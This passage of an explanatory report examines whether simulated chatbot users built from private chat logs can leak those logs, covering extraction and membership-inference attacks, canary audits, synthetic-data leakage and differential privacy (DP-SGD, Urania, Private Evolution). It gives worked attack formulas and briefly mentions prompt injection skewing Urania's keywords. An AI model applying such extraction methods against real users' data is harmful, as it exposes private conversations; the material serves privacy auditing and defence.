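A cluster also doesn't show which traits occur together in the same person. Suppose 60% of its users are in a hurry, 60% take medicine every day and 60% live far from a pharmacy. A persona with all three traits might describe nobody, even though each trait is common, because three groups of that size can have no member in common. The developer could count combinations of traits instead, but the groups shrink quickly. Ten yes-or-no traits divide 100,000 users into 1,024 combinations, with about 98 people in each on average. With 14 traits, the average is about six, and almost every combination would fall below any sensible minimum group size.

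The nurse's three conversations would probably be grouped into three different clusters, about medicine, employment disputes and letters to employers. None of the cluster descriptions would show that the seizure led to the request for different hours, and that the request led to the tribunal. An assistant that knew this might warn her that the letter could affect her case. A persona written from just one of the clusters wouldn't test whether the assistant gives that warning.

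Clio can also add traits that users don't have. In guidance for the pilot's researchers, Anthropic warns that if a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will supply one even when there is no evidence. For example, if asked about a user's attitude to running, Claude might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers to sit still. Questions such as "What kind of person is this user?" encourage such guesses. Anthropic recommends always allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

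Cluster sizes are also unreliable. Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, and each run puts a conversation in only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. A developer who wants the right mix of personas should count users in fixed categories and use the clusters only to add detail.

### Has anyone built simulated users this way?

No team appears to have published simulated users of an AI assistant whose personas come only from descriptions of many people's conversations, though several projects have done part of this.

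*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to building personas from group patterns. It tests how well assistants find out what software a user wants, with personas taken from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. SWE-chat's creators had already sorted its users into types. Chen and colleagues kept three types, which cover about 80% of the collection: experts who give exact details, users who make vague requests and users who keep changing their minds. They left out the rest, which SWE-chat labels "Other". They then refined each persona using individual real conversations, so the personas don't come purely from group patterns. Protecting privacy wasn't one of their aims.

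Even three broad types made a clear difference to the results. On a scale from −1 to 1, the match between the assistants' written requirements and the user's true ones averaged 0.61 for experts, 0.43 for vague users and 0.44 for those who changed their minds. Two people who didn't know which persona the simulator was playing identified it correctly 95.8% of the time. This confirms that the types are distinct, but doesn't show that they behave like the developers in SWE-chat.

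Bück-Kaeffer, Chooi and colleagues (2025) had privacy in mind in *BluePrint*, but they simulated users of the social network Bluesky. They grouped 236,331 people by the content and style of their posts, with at least ten people in each group, and trained models to act like a member of a group. When people saw a real post beside one from the best trained model, they picked the real one 56.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the best untrained model, they picked the real one 71.9% of the time. Training barely improved predictions of what users would do next, such as liking a post or following someone, raising the score from 0.33 to 0.35 out of 1. The models learned from people's actual posts, with identifiers masked, so grouping the users did not remove the risk of memorisation.

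In other projects, the personas don't represent groups of human users. *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026) describes five personas written from clusters of 41,300 posts on Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. Every trait was closer in meaning to its own cluster than to the others, so a model can at least describe a cluster faithfully. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) describes personas based on "anonymized, aggregated behavioral patterns", but each one seems to combine many actions by a single customer with a guess at their age and income, so it could still identify someone. More often, researchers design the personas themselves, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) did for most of *PersonaChatBench*, a test of 20 models with simulated patients, travellers and other users.

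An outside developer could write personas from Anthropic's published cluster descriptions of recent conversations and run the simulator, but only Anthropic could compare the results with the conversations themselves.

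## Can a trained simulator be shared in place of the logs?

A company could keep its logs private and share only a simulator trained on them. Something close to this has happened with OSHIAI, a Japanese app where fans chat with AI versions of real idols and streamers. In *Development of an Evaluation System for a Fan-Engagement Chat Application*, Fujita, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) needed simulated fans to test the app's chatbots. Two members of the team worked for the company, but the study used only an adapter made from logs the company had anonymised. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how an existing model writes. This one was trained on fans' messages from August 2025, with personal details replaced by a mask label. It modified a version of Google's Gemma 3 with only 270 million parameters.

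The simulator learned how fans talk about idols and live streams, but it often wrote nonsense. In one message it addressed the chatbot by the mask label, followed by the affectionate suffix "-chan". The label is harmless, but it shows that the adapter had learned what usually fills that position. If the masking had regularly missed a name there, the simulator might have written that name instead. Fujita and colleagues report no test for leaked text.

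### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

If a company trains a simulator on private conversations, including the fictional nurse's three, and lets anyone download it, her messages could be exposed in several ways.

A model has memorised a passage if training on that passage made the model assign it an unusually high probability. For example, the simulator might assign a far higher probability to "my epilepsy tablets are on the mainland til thursday" than to the same sentence with another illness and another day.

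Extraction means getting the model to write out the passage. A stranger could type "As the only school nurse on" and let the simulator continue. If it adds "Brannay, I would like to start at ten", the stranger learns the island's name and part of the letter.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The head teacher has the nurse's letter because she sent it to them. They could calculate

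score = log P(letter | simulator) − log P(letter | original model)

where the original model is the one the company started from. If the score is much higher than for similar letters, she probably wrote hers with the chatbot's help. This would reveal more if the company had trained the simulator only on conversations about, say, legal disputes. The head teacher could also test guesses, by swapping in different illnesses and seeing which version the simulator finds most probable.

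A model can also complete a sentence correctly without having memorised it, because many sentences are predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare training text with similar text that the model never saw. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. It reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages from its training data, but also for nearly 2% of the unseen ones. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives.

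The same comparison works for a single text. If N similar unseen letters have been scored, the p-value for the nurse's letter is

p = (1 + number of unseen letters that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If 99 unseen letters all score lower than hers, p is 0.01. An attacker who uses this cutoff will wrongly flag an unseen letter at most 1% of the time, provided the letters are comparable.

A model may also never output text it has memorised. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on books, they counted some passages of 50 tokens as memorised even though the model had only about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of generating them. Nobody could extract such a passage by sampling, but someone who has the text and the model can still calculate its probability. A company that samples a million messages from its simulator and finds no copies has therefore learned little about the risk of membership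 inference.

### Measuring leakage with canaries

Canaries are invented texts that developers plant in training data to measure leakage. They write a large set of similar texts, add a random half to the training data and leave out the rest. If an attacker can tell the two halves apart using the trained model, the model leaks. Because the texts are invented, developers can read, repeat and publish them without exposing anyone.

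Repeated text is the most at risk of being reproduced word for word. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports a test in which the model Comma was given the beginnings of passages from its training data. It wrote the next 50 tokens exactly in 0.9% of attempts for passages that occurred once, 1.1% for those that occurred two to nine times, and 48.5% for those that occurred ten or more times. The last group had only 26 passages, and the data were general text rather than chats. In chat logs, text is repeated when someone pastes in the same letter each time they want a change. The clean-up of UserLM's training data targeted common templates, so it could have missed a letter that one person pasted in ten times.

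Unusual text is also at risk, because a model can't predict an odd name or number from general patterns and has to memorize it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested secrets planted in chat-style data and found that those made of rare tokens consistently leaked the most. Other kinds leaked significantly only when they appeared 16 times as often. The nurse's March message appears once and uses common words, so a stranger probably couldn't extract it. The name of a small island is riskier, particularly if it appears in every draft of her letter.

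### Releasing only synthetic conversations

A company can also keep the simulator private, use it to generate synthetic conversations and release only those. An attacker then has a fixed set of texts and can't prompt the model or get probabilities from it.

*The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B with an adapter, once on film reviews and once on news articles. Each dataset had 1,000 possible canaries, most of them 50 words long, and about half went into the training data, 12 copies each. The researchers scored attacks by AUC, the chance that an attacker ranks a planted canary above an unplanted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Attackers with access to the model scored between 0.91 and 0.999. Those with only the synthetic text scored between 0.62 and 0.74 with their best method, which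 counted how often each word followed another.

The synthetic text contained hardly any readable copies of the canaries, so a staff member looking for copied sentences would have found nothing wrong. On average, 4.9 of a canary's four-word sequences appeared somewhere in the synthetic reviews when the canary had been in the training data, compared with 4.1 when it hadn't. In these tests, a canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model.

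The strangest canaries were the easiest to detect in the model but almost impossible to find in the synthetic text, because a model asked for an ordinary film review rarely writes anything like them. In the synthetic film reviews, the easiest canaries to detect were those with an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending. Letters to employers often follow this pattern, with a stock opening followed by facts that fit only one person.

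These attackers knew the exact text of each canary and had four other models trained on the same private data with different canaries. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers rarely know so much.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) found a stronger attack that doesn't need the extra models, described in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on about 466,000 emails from the energy company Enron, including 3,000 canaries, and used it to generate 100,000 synthetic emails. They then trained a second copy of Gemma on the synthetic emails and measured the probability it assigned to each canary. Small traces of a canary spread over thousands of synthetic emails add up in the second model. The table shows the share of planted canaries the attack detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of unplanted ones, a setting where random guessing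 would detect 1%.

| Planted text | 10 copies | 3 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Real Enron emails | 12.3% | not tested |
| Invented emails, ordinary wording | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| Invented emails, partly garbled | 32.7% | 2.4% |
| Random tokens | 2.4% | not tested |

The older method of counting word pairs detected less than 2% of any type, even with ten copies. A company relying on it would have concluded that its synthetic emails leaked almost nothing. If a better attack appears after the emails are public, the company can't withdraw them.

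The attack worked far better with access to the fine-tuned model, identifying some of the garbled canaries perfectly. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that keeping the model private gives significant protection, at least with ten copies and 100,000 emails. They didn't test other amounts of synthetic text. The drop from ten copies to three suggests that a message written once, like the nurse's, would be hard to detect from synthetic text. But the second model could also supply the endings of some planted emails, so the risk isn't limited to membership inference.

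### Real leaks and coincidences

When a real person's phone number appears in synthetic text, the model may have generated it by chance. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, separate leaks from coincidences by splitting a dataset at random and training on only one half. In one test, they fine-tuned a small Gemma model on financial documents containing invented personal details. The synthetic documents contained 763 details that each appeared in only one record, 492 from the training half and 271 from the half left out of training. The 271 can't be leaks from fine-tuning. Since the halves were about the same size, roughly as many of the 492 were probably coincidences too, which leaves about 220 real leaks. A coincidental match can still do harm, because the number's owner may get unwanted calls.

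Amin and colleagues also tried a simpler way to make synthetic data, which was to have Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each record without copying exact sentences or including personal details. They then took the 5% of records least like the others and checked whether any rewritten text was close to them in meaning. With this check, they could identify which of these records had been rewritten, with an AUC of 0.93 for New York Times readers' comments and 0.86 for tweets. The rewrites often changed the wording a lot but kept the unusual combination of facts. On Panorama, a collection about invented people, their best attack scored 0.73 against rewritten records and 0.53 against text from a fine-tuned model. On the financial documents, the two methods leaked about equally.

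Many companies use a less demanding check that measures how close the synthetic data are to the real records. The data pass if they are, on the whole, no closer to the training records than other real records are. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) argues that these checks are inadequate because they rely on averages or similar statistics, while the people most at risk are the unusual ones. A set of synthetic conversations could pass even if one of them described the nurse exactly.

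Ganev and De Cristofaro's paper is about tables of data, but the legal argument also applies to chat. European data protection law stops applying only once information is anonymous, and regulators ask whether a person can be singled out, linked to other records or have something inferred about them. The paper matches these risks to known attacks, including membership inference for linking. It argues that a company should test the model as well as any dataset it produces, because anyone who can use the model can generate as much data as they like. Synthetic data without further protection fails the paper's test, so by its reasoning a company can't assume that releasing a simulator exempts its users' conversations from the law.

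### Why user simulators may leak more

Most chatbots learn to write the assistant's side of a conversation. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies bots that book restaurants and hotels. These bots read the user's messages but are never trained to write them, and the researchers argue that the messages therefore can't be extracted. The bots do write a short record of each request, with details such as the restaurant, the time and a phone number.

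Those records leaked anyway. The attackers could see the bot's probabilities for each next word, and they kept the 100 outputs most likely to come from training. When they had no prior knowledge, up to 67% of the individual details and up to 26% of the complete records they extracted were real training data. When they already knew part of a record, the highest rates were 100% for details and more than 70% for complete records. One cause was that the training data repeated the record at every turn.

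A user simulator lacks the protection that Zhang and colleagues describe, because it learns to write users' own words. Training also rewards it for predicting misspellings, abrupt phrasing and odd details, which make a message more realistic but also more distinctive. A developer could leave out the most unusual messages, but the simulator would then behave less like real users. Leaks would also be hard to spot, because a good simulator regularly writes phrases like "ferrys off", which would stand out in an assistant's polished reply.

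How much a simulator memorises also depends on how many of its weights are trained. Mitchell and colleagues found that small adapters mostly memorised text close to what the model would have written anyway. When they retrained all the weights of a 1-billion-parameter model, it memorised even random tokens after training on ten copies of them. OSHIAI's small adapter may therefore have retained little, though it also made a poor simulator. Microsoft, by contrast, retrained all 8 billion of UserLM's parameters.

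### No published test of a released simulator

Nobody appears to have published a leakage test of UserLM-8b or any other downloadable user simulator. In UserLM's model card, Microsoft warns that the model may stray from its role, invent requirements or reproduce biases in its training data, but doesn't mention memorisation. In August 2026, the card showed 3,467 downloads in the previous month. Stanford's HumanLM-Opinion, another public simulator, was trained on Reddit users' replies in discussions of personal problems. Without a test, there is no evidence either way on whether these models leak their training data.

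UserLM would be a good model to test because its training conversations are already public, so a successful attack would reveal little new information. Naous and colleagues also set aside 17,943 conversations from people who were not in the training data, the kind of comparison group Cooper and colleagues recommend. If UserLM assigned clearly higher probabilities to the training messages than to these, it would have memorised something about them. Microsoft could run this check easily, but it would be harder for outsiders because the company didn't release the list of which conversations went into which group.

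A company with private logs could go further and plant canaries before training. They should look like real users' messages, with ordinary openings and unusual details, and some should appear only once. If an attack extracts them from the simulator, the company knows it isn't safe to release. If the attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed, and only a mathematical guarantee can rule that out in advance.

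## What does differential privacy guarantee, and to whom?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data, or a single record, can change what a company releases. This limit holds against attacks nobody has invented yet, even if the attacker knows everything else in the logs. Near and Darais (2023) explain in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, that the result of an analysis will be about the same whether or not you contribute your data.

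Companies keep this promise by adding random noise. How much the promise protects you depends on how close "about the same" is, and on whether "your data" means one message, one conversation or everything you ever wrote.

### The definition and a noisy count

Take two sets of logs, D and D′, that are identical except that only one of them contains the fictional nurse's March conversation. M is a method that turns logs into a release, with some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

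Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with her conversation as without it, apart from a small allowance, δ. The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

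δ gives a weaker guarantee than people suggest when they describe it as the chance that the protection fails, as Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*. In their example, a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular employee complained, then sees a noisy count of how many employees feel unsupported. With pure differential privacy (δ = 0) at ε = 0.1, the manager's estimate must stay between 48% and 52%. With a δ of one in ten million, Kazan and colleagues can promise that range with a probability of at least 99%, not the 99.99999% that the common description implies.

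A count shows how the noise works. Suppose that 300 conversations in the logs, including the nurse's, are about a prescription that the user can't collect. Without hers there would be 299. Before publishing the count, the company adds a random whole number x, which it draws with probability

Pr(x) = (1 − e^−ε)/(1 + e^−ε) × e^(−ε|x|)

At ε = 1, the company adds 0 in 46.2% of draws, +1 in 17.0%, +2 in 6.25% and +3 in 2.30%. The corresponding negative numbers are equally likely. If it publishes 302, the noise was +2 (6.25%) if the nurse's conversation is in the logs, or +3 (2.30%) if it isn't. The first probability is 2.7 times the second, which is the largest ratio ε = 1 allows. No published number can give stronger evidence about whether her conversation is in the logs.

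At ε = 1, the noise is between −3 and +3 about 97% of the time, so the count of 300 is usually accurate to within 1%. At ε = 0.1, the equivalent range is −35 to +35. The amount of noise doesn't depend on the size of the count, so rare problems are the first to be obscured. A count of 30,000 would barely change at either setting, but a count of 3 would be unreliable even at ε = 1.

### From epsilon to an attacker's belief

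Suppose the head teacher thinks there is a probability p that the nurse's conversation is in the logs. Under pure differential privacy, Kazan and colleagues show, seeing the release can raise that belief to at most

p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε)

| ε | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04% | 10.4% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 15% | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% |
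| 5 | 60% | 94% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 97% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

These are the highest levels of belief that the guarantee permits for an attacker who knows every other conversation in the logs. Most attackers know far less, and would learn less than this from most releases. But at ε = 8 the guarantee no longer prevents the head teacher from going from a faint suspicion to near certainty.

Kazan and colleagues point out that differential privacy limits how many percentage points a risk can rise, as well as the ratio by which it can grow. They are answering critics who object to a limit on ratios because people may not care if a tiny risk triples but may care a lot if a large one grows slightly. The largest possible rise is (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1), which is 24 points at ε = 1, from 38% to 62%. The limit is very weak at ε = 8, where it allows a rise of 96 points.

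### Using the same logs more than once

Each release from the same logs uses up some of the privacy budget. Under the composition rule, if a company publishes one result at ε₁ and another at ε₂, the guarantee for the two together is ε₁ + ε₂, because an attacker can multiply the evidence from both. A company that answered one question a day about the same logs at ε = 0.1 would reach a total ε of 36.5 in a year.

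The simple sum is the total when every answer reveals as much as it possibly could. That is very unlikely over hundreds of answers, so a tighter theorem gives a lower total if we allow a small δ. With a δ of one in a million, the year's total falls from 36.5 to about 13.9.

Further work on a finished release uses no more of the privacy budget, as long as nobody goes back to the logs. A developer can turn a noisy table into personas, give them to any simulator and publish the conversations, and the original guarantee still holds. But if the developer writes ten personas from the table and keeps the one that best matches real users, that choice depends on the logs, so it also needs noise and a share of the budget.

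### Training a simulator with DP-SGD

The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). In ordinary training, the software takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, which is a list of numbers showing how to change the model's weights so that it predicts that example better. It then averages the gradients and changes the weights slightly in that direction. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and change the weights a lot.

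DP-SGD picks each batch at random and clips every gradient, which means shrinking any that is longer than a set length C. It then adds noise to the total before changing the weights:

new weights = old weights − (η/B) × (Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

Here gᵢ is the gradient for example i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, B is the batch size and η sets the size of the step. The noise for each weight has standard deviation σ × C, and the developer chooses σ. If C is 1 and the nurse's letter has a gradient of length 5, the software divides that gradient by 5. It leaves a routine message's gradient of length 0.8 unchanged. No example can then move the total by more than C, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size.

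Every training step uses some of the privacy budget. Software called a privacy accountant tracks the total used, and training has to stop when it reaches the chosen ε. Choosing batches at random reduces how much each step uses, because most batches don't include the nurse's letter.

The guarantee covers the trained model and any text it generates. It limits the membership inference attacks that threaten an ordinary simulator. At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the texts that weren't in the training data can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of those that were. At ε = 8, the guarantee would still allow an attacker with the same error rate to flag nearly all of them.

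Clipping most affects messages that the model predicts badly, and a simulator needs some of those to sound like real users. A habit that thousands of people share, such as leaving out apostrophes, should survive because their small contributions add up, but a rare detail like the ferry probably wouldn't. Annamalai and colleagues note that differential privacy often reduces quality most for outliers and underrepresented groups.

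### One conversation or one person?

The definition compares logs that differ by one record, and the company decides what counts as a record. This choice, called the unit of privacy, can matter more than ε. If the unit is one conversation, the guarantee hides whether any single conversation was in the logs. Someone with k conversations gets a weaker guarantee, because removing that person means removing all k, and each removal can multiply the probability of a result by up to e^ε. The limit for the whole person is therefore k × ε.

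The table shows the limits when each unit has ε = 0.5. The nurse wrote 6 messages in 3 conversations on 3 days, and a heavy user wrote 200 messages in 40 conversations over 30 days.

| Unit of privacy | Limit for the nurse | Limit for the heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 3 | 100 |
| One conversation | 1.5 | 20 |
| One day's use | 1.5 | 15 |
| Everything the user wrote | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The heavy user's epsilon of 20 allows a result to be up to 485 million times as likely with that person's data as without it. An attacker who starts out 1% sure that the data was included could end up practically certain. A guarantee advertised as an epsilon of 0.5 therefore wouldn't prevent a release from exposing the heavy user, though a release won't necessarily do so.

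A δ weakens the guarantee further. If δ is one in a million for each conversation, the standard formula gives a combined δ of more than 700 for 40 conversations. Since no probability can exceed 1, the formula then gives the heavy user no guarantee. A closer analysis of the company's method may give a lower figure, but the company has to do that work.

A guarantee that covers each text separately gives the weakest protection to the people who use an assistant most. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) argues that, because users contribute different numbers of texts to the training data, only a guarantee for the whole user protects everyone equally.

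Suppose the heavy user mentions having epilepsy in all 40 conversations, and a company uses them to write a persona. Removing any one conversation would hardly change the persona, because the other 39 still mention epilepsy. The persona could therefore easily reveal the illness even under a guarantee for single conversations. A guarantee for the whole user requires the same persona to be about as likely without any of the 40 conversations.

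A faithful portrait of one person can't meet that requirement at a small ε, because nobody would have written it without that person's history. A company that wants user-level protection has to base its personas on what many people have in common. Writing up the nurse's three conversations and then adding noise to the result would not provide that protection.

### Limits on each user's contribution

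User-level protection requires a limit on how much any one person can contribute, because without one, no fixed amount of noise could hide the heaviest user. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* compares two ways of setting this limit when fine-tuning a language model.

One method, called group privacy, keeps at most k records from each user and protects each record more strongly. For a user-level ε of 1 and a limit of five conversations, each conversation gets ε = 0.2, and a count needs about five times as much noise as it would with one conversation per user. The method also discards the heavy user's other 35 conversations. A limit of one adds the least noise, but the nurse's question about the ferry then has only a one in three chance of being kept.

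The other method changes DP-SGD itself. It samples a fixed number of each user's texts, combines their gradients into one, and clips that combined gradient. This puts the same limit on how far each user can move the model in one step, even if one of them pasted the same letter into ten conversations. The experiments used the same number of texts for every user, and the paper suggests that varying that number might make the model more useful.

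Limits also change whose behaviour the simulator learns. Without them, a person with 40 conversations has 40 times the influence of a person with one. Limits make the training data represent people more equally, which suits a developer who wants a realistic range of users. They are less suitable for a developer who wants to know how often something happens per conversation, because heavy users account for many of the conversations.

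To apply a limit, the company must know which conversations belong to the same person. It therefore has to apply the limit before it removes account identifiers, or replace them with random user numbers that it keeps until training ends. Somebody with two accounts would still count as two people.

### Urania

Google's Urania summarizes chatbot use, as Anthropic's Clio does, but with a differential privacy guarantee. It adds noise wherever information passes from single conversations to a group (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025).

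Like Clio, Urania starts by summarising the conversations and turning the summaries into embeddings. A differentially private algorithm then picks the cluster centres, and Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model chooses up to five keywords per conversation from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the keywords with the highest totals. A model then writes each cluster's description from those keywords alone.

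The limit of five keywords per conversation is a contribution limit, meaning that one conversation can change at most five counts. Each count therefore needs five times the noise it would need if a conversation could supply only one keyword. Prompt injection might make the model choose strange keywords, but the nurse's conversation still contributes no more than five, however many conversations an attacker plants around it.

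Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared its descriptions with those from a simplified copy of Clio. The total ε in the table includes the privacy budget used to choose the keyword list.

| Total ε | Share of the Clio copy's topics that Urania captured | Final clusters |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | – |
| 17 | 72% | about 3,700 |
| 14 | 46% | about 3,300 |
| 8 | 27% | – |
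| 5 | 8% | about 300 |

Quality falls steeply even at budgets far too large to guarantee much privacy, mainly because of the clustering. With more noise, the algorithm finds fewer useful centres, and some end up so far from the data that no conversation is assigned to them.

A language model that compared the descriptions nevertheless preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent keywords make descriptions more focused, but Urania's descriptions look less focused in their examples. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio copy filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because the keyword list had nothing about Russian. When the model scored each description separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5.

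For personas, it also matters whether a release shows which traits occur together. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) had a model answer set questions about WildChat using only the released information. With Urania's descriptions, the model answered 6% to 7% correctly at ε = 1 to 10. With SHIP's artificial table of categories, which preserves the links between them, it answered 53% to 63% correctly. The test probably favours SHIP, because the reference answers, like SHIP's table, used categories with three levels of detail, and because SHIP was designed to answer questions known in advance. But a persona writer also knows in advance which traits matter, so a table like SHIP's may be the better starting point.

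Large amounts of data make a much smaller ε possible. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM…* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg et al., 2026) used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images and published roughly 800 clusters, such as "Transforming Photos into Artistic Oil Paintings", with a total ε of at most 0.04 and a δ of zero. Selecting the conversations at random probably helped, because an attacker can't know whether a given conversation was in the sample. For example, if a method with ε = 1 uses each conversation with a probability of 1 in 100, the effective ε is about 0.017.

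The unit of privacy is still one conversation. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes ε as a limit on "any single user's contributions", but the proof covers adding or removing a single conversation. Liu and colleagues list user-level protection as an open problem. This matters less than usual at ε = 0.04, because even for someone with 40 conversations in the data, the limit would be 1.6.

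In its study of Recorder, a transcription app, Google guarantees ε = 1 for everything a user contributes. A guarantee of ε = 0.04 per conversation is stronger only for people with fewer than 25 conversations.

Attacks on Urania support the theory, though some of the evidence is weak. Liu and colleagues included one sensitive conversation among 99 others in half of 200 runs, then tried to tell from the descriptions whether it was there. Their attack scored an AUC of 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the Clio copy, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With so few runs, the difference between the two scores could be due to chance.

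Annamalai and colleagues ran a harder test in which they used the list of possible diseases as Urania's keyword list. At ε = 25, 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise had added diseases to the descriptions of clusters where no patient had them. At ε = 50, 58% to 100% of the confident answers were right.

### Where the guarantee stops

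Differential privacy protects people from those who see the release, but not from staff who can read the raw conversations. Near and Darais warn that a leak of the raw data cancels the guarantee completely. Encryption and secure hardware can reduce this risk. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google's Recorder app uses them. The phone encrypts the transcript, and only approved software inside a sealed part of a server's processor can decrypt it. A model there sorts transcripts by topic, and Google receives only noisy totals. The designers acknowledge that this kind of hardware has known weaknesses.

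A secret that many users share can also leak. If 500 employees paste the same confidential memo into a chatbot, removing one employee's data leaves 499 copies, so noise that hides one person won't hide the memo. Knop and Liu point out that Urania publishes only keywords common to several users, which protects a detail that one person mentions but not the name of a secret project that a whole department discusses. Similarly, if the head teacher and two colleagues also ask the chatbot about the nurse's seizure, a guarantee for everything she wrote doesn't cover their conversations.

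The guarantee also permits true conclusions about groups. If a study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer may consider a smoker a higher risk, whether or not the smoker took part. Kazan and colleagues treat this as knowledge about the population rather than a leak about one person. Likewise, a company could publish an accurate finding that most people who ask about missed ferries are worried about medicine. The nurse's neighbours might then draw conclusions about her even if she had never used the assistant.

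Finally, a company can call a release differentially private at any ε. Apple uses ε = 16 for each user's data each day when it learns new words for its keyboard, according to a list of deployments on the blog *Ted is writing things*. That allows a ratio of e^16, or almost 9 million, and the total ε grows with each day of use. Apple adds the noise on the user's device, so it never receives the exact data, a protection that ε doesn't measure. A large ε can still make attacks harder in practice, as the test of Urania at ε = 25 shows. But the evidence is that a particular attack failed, and a better one might succeed.

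Even accurate figures can be hard to compare, because the same noise satisfies many pairs of ε and δ. By one standard conversion, a company could report the same release as ε = 2.2 with a δ of one in 100,000, or as ε = 3.0 with a δ of one in a billion. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) proposes reporting a single number instead. That number would show how strong the guarantee is for one unit, but the company would still have to state whether the unit is a conversation or a person.

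## How are differentially private conversations made, and what is lost?

A company can use differential privacy to turn its logs into synthetic conversations, which it can share and reuse without using any more of the privacy budget. The methods differ mainly in how much of the private text the generating model receives. The model may be trained on that text, be given it as input during generation, or get only noisy feedback on the conversations it generates.

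### Training a generator on private text

The most direct method is to fine-tune a language model on the logs with DP-SGD, then use it to generate as many new texts as the company wants. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (Yu, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the instructions people give chatbots. Companies pay annotators to read such instructions and to write or rank answers. Training a model privately doesn't help a user whose message an annotator has already read, so the researchers generated synthetic instructions for annotators to read instead.

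Researchers took 180,000 instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, discarded the assistants' replies and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the instructions, adding noise during training to protect privacy. One model then wrote a million synthetic instructions. The training noise had distorted their mix of topics. To correct this, the researchers grouped the synthetic instructions into 1,000 clusters and counted how many real instructions were closest to each cluster. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every count, then selected about 310,000 synthetic instructions from the clusters in proportion to the noisy counts.

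The fine-tuning had an ε of 5.94, and the counts raised the total only to 5.98 because counting uses the data once, while training uses it at every step. An assistant trained on the corrected instructions had an 8.6% higher win rate than one trained on the uncorrected set. In a separate test with reinforcement learning, synthetic instructions worked about as well as real ones.

The unit of privacy is one instruction. The instructions come without replies or follow-up messages, so a simulator can't learn from them how users react to an answer or when they leave.

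### Private Evolution and Aug-PE

Private Evolution doesn't train the generator at all. Lin and colleagues developed it for images, and Xie and colleagues adapted it to text under the name Aug-PE. McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, describe the procedure:

1. A language model that has never seen the logs writes a set of candidate texts.
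2. The model writes variations of each candidate, for instance by filling in blanks.
3. Software turns the variations and the private records into embeddings. For each private record, it gives one vote to the closest variation.
4. The software adds Gaussian noise to every vote count.
5. It keeps some of the variations as candidates for the next round. Aug-PE keeps those with the most votes.

The model receives only text that it wrote, so a company can use an outside model without sending it any logs. But each round uses the private records again, so more rounds require more noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 2√(T ln(1.25/δ))/ε votes, where T is the number of rounds. For ten rounds with ε = 0.5 and a δ of one in a million, that is about 47 votes.

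Voting can only select from texts the model has written. If the model never writes a hurried, lowercase message about a missed ferry, the fictional nurse's vote goes to a blander text.

### Adding noise as the text is written

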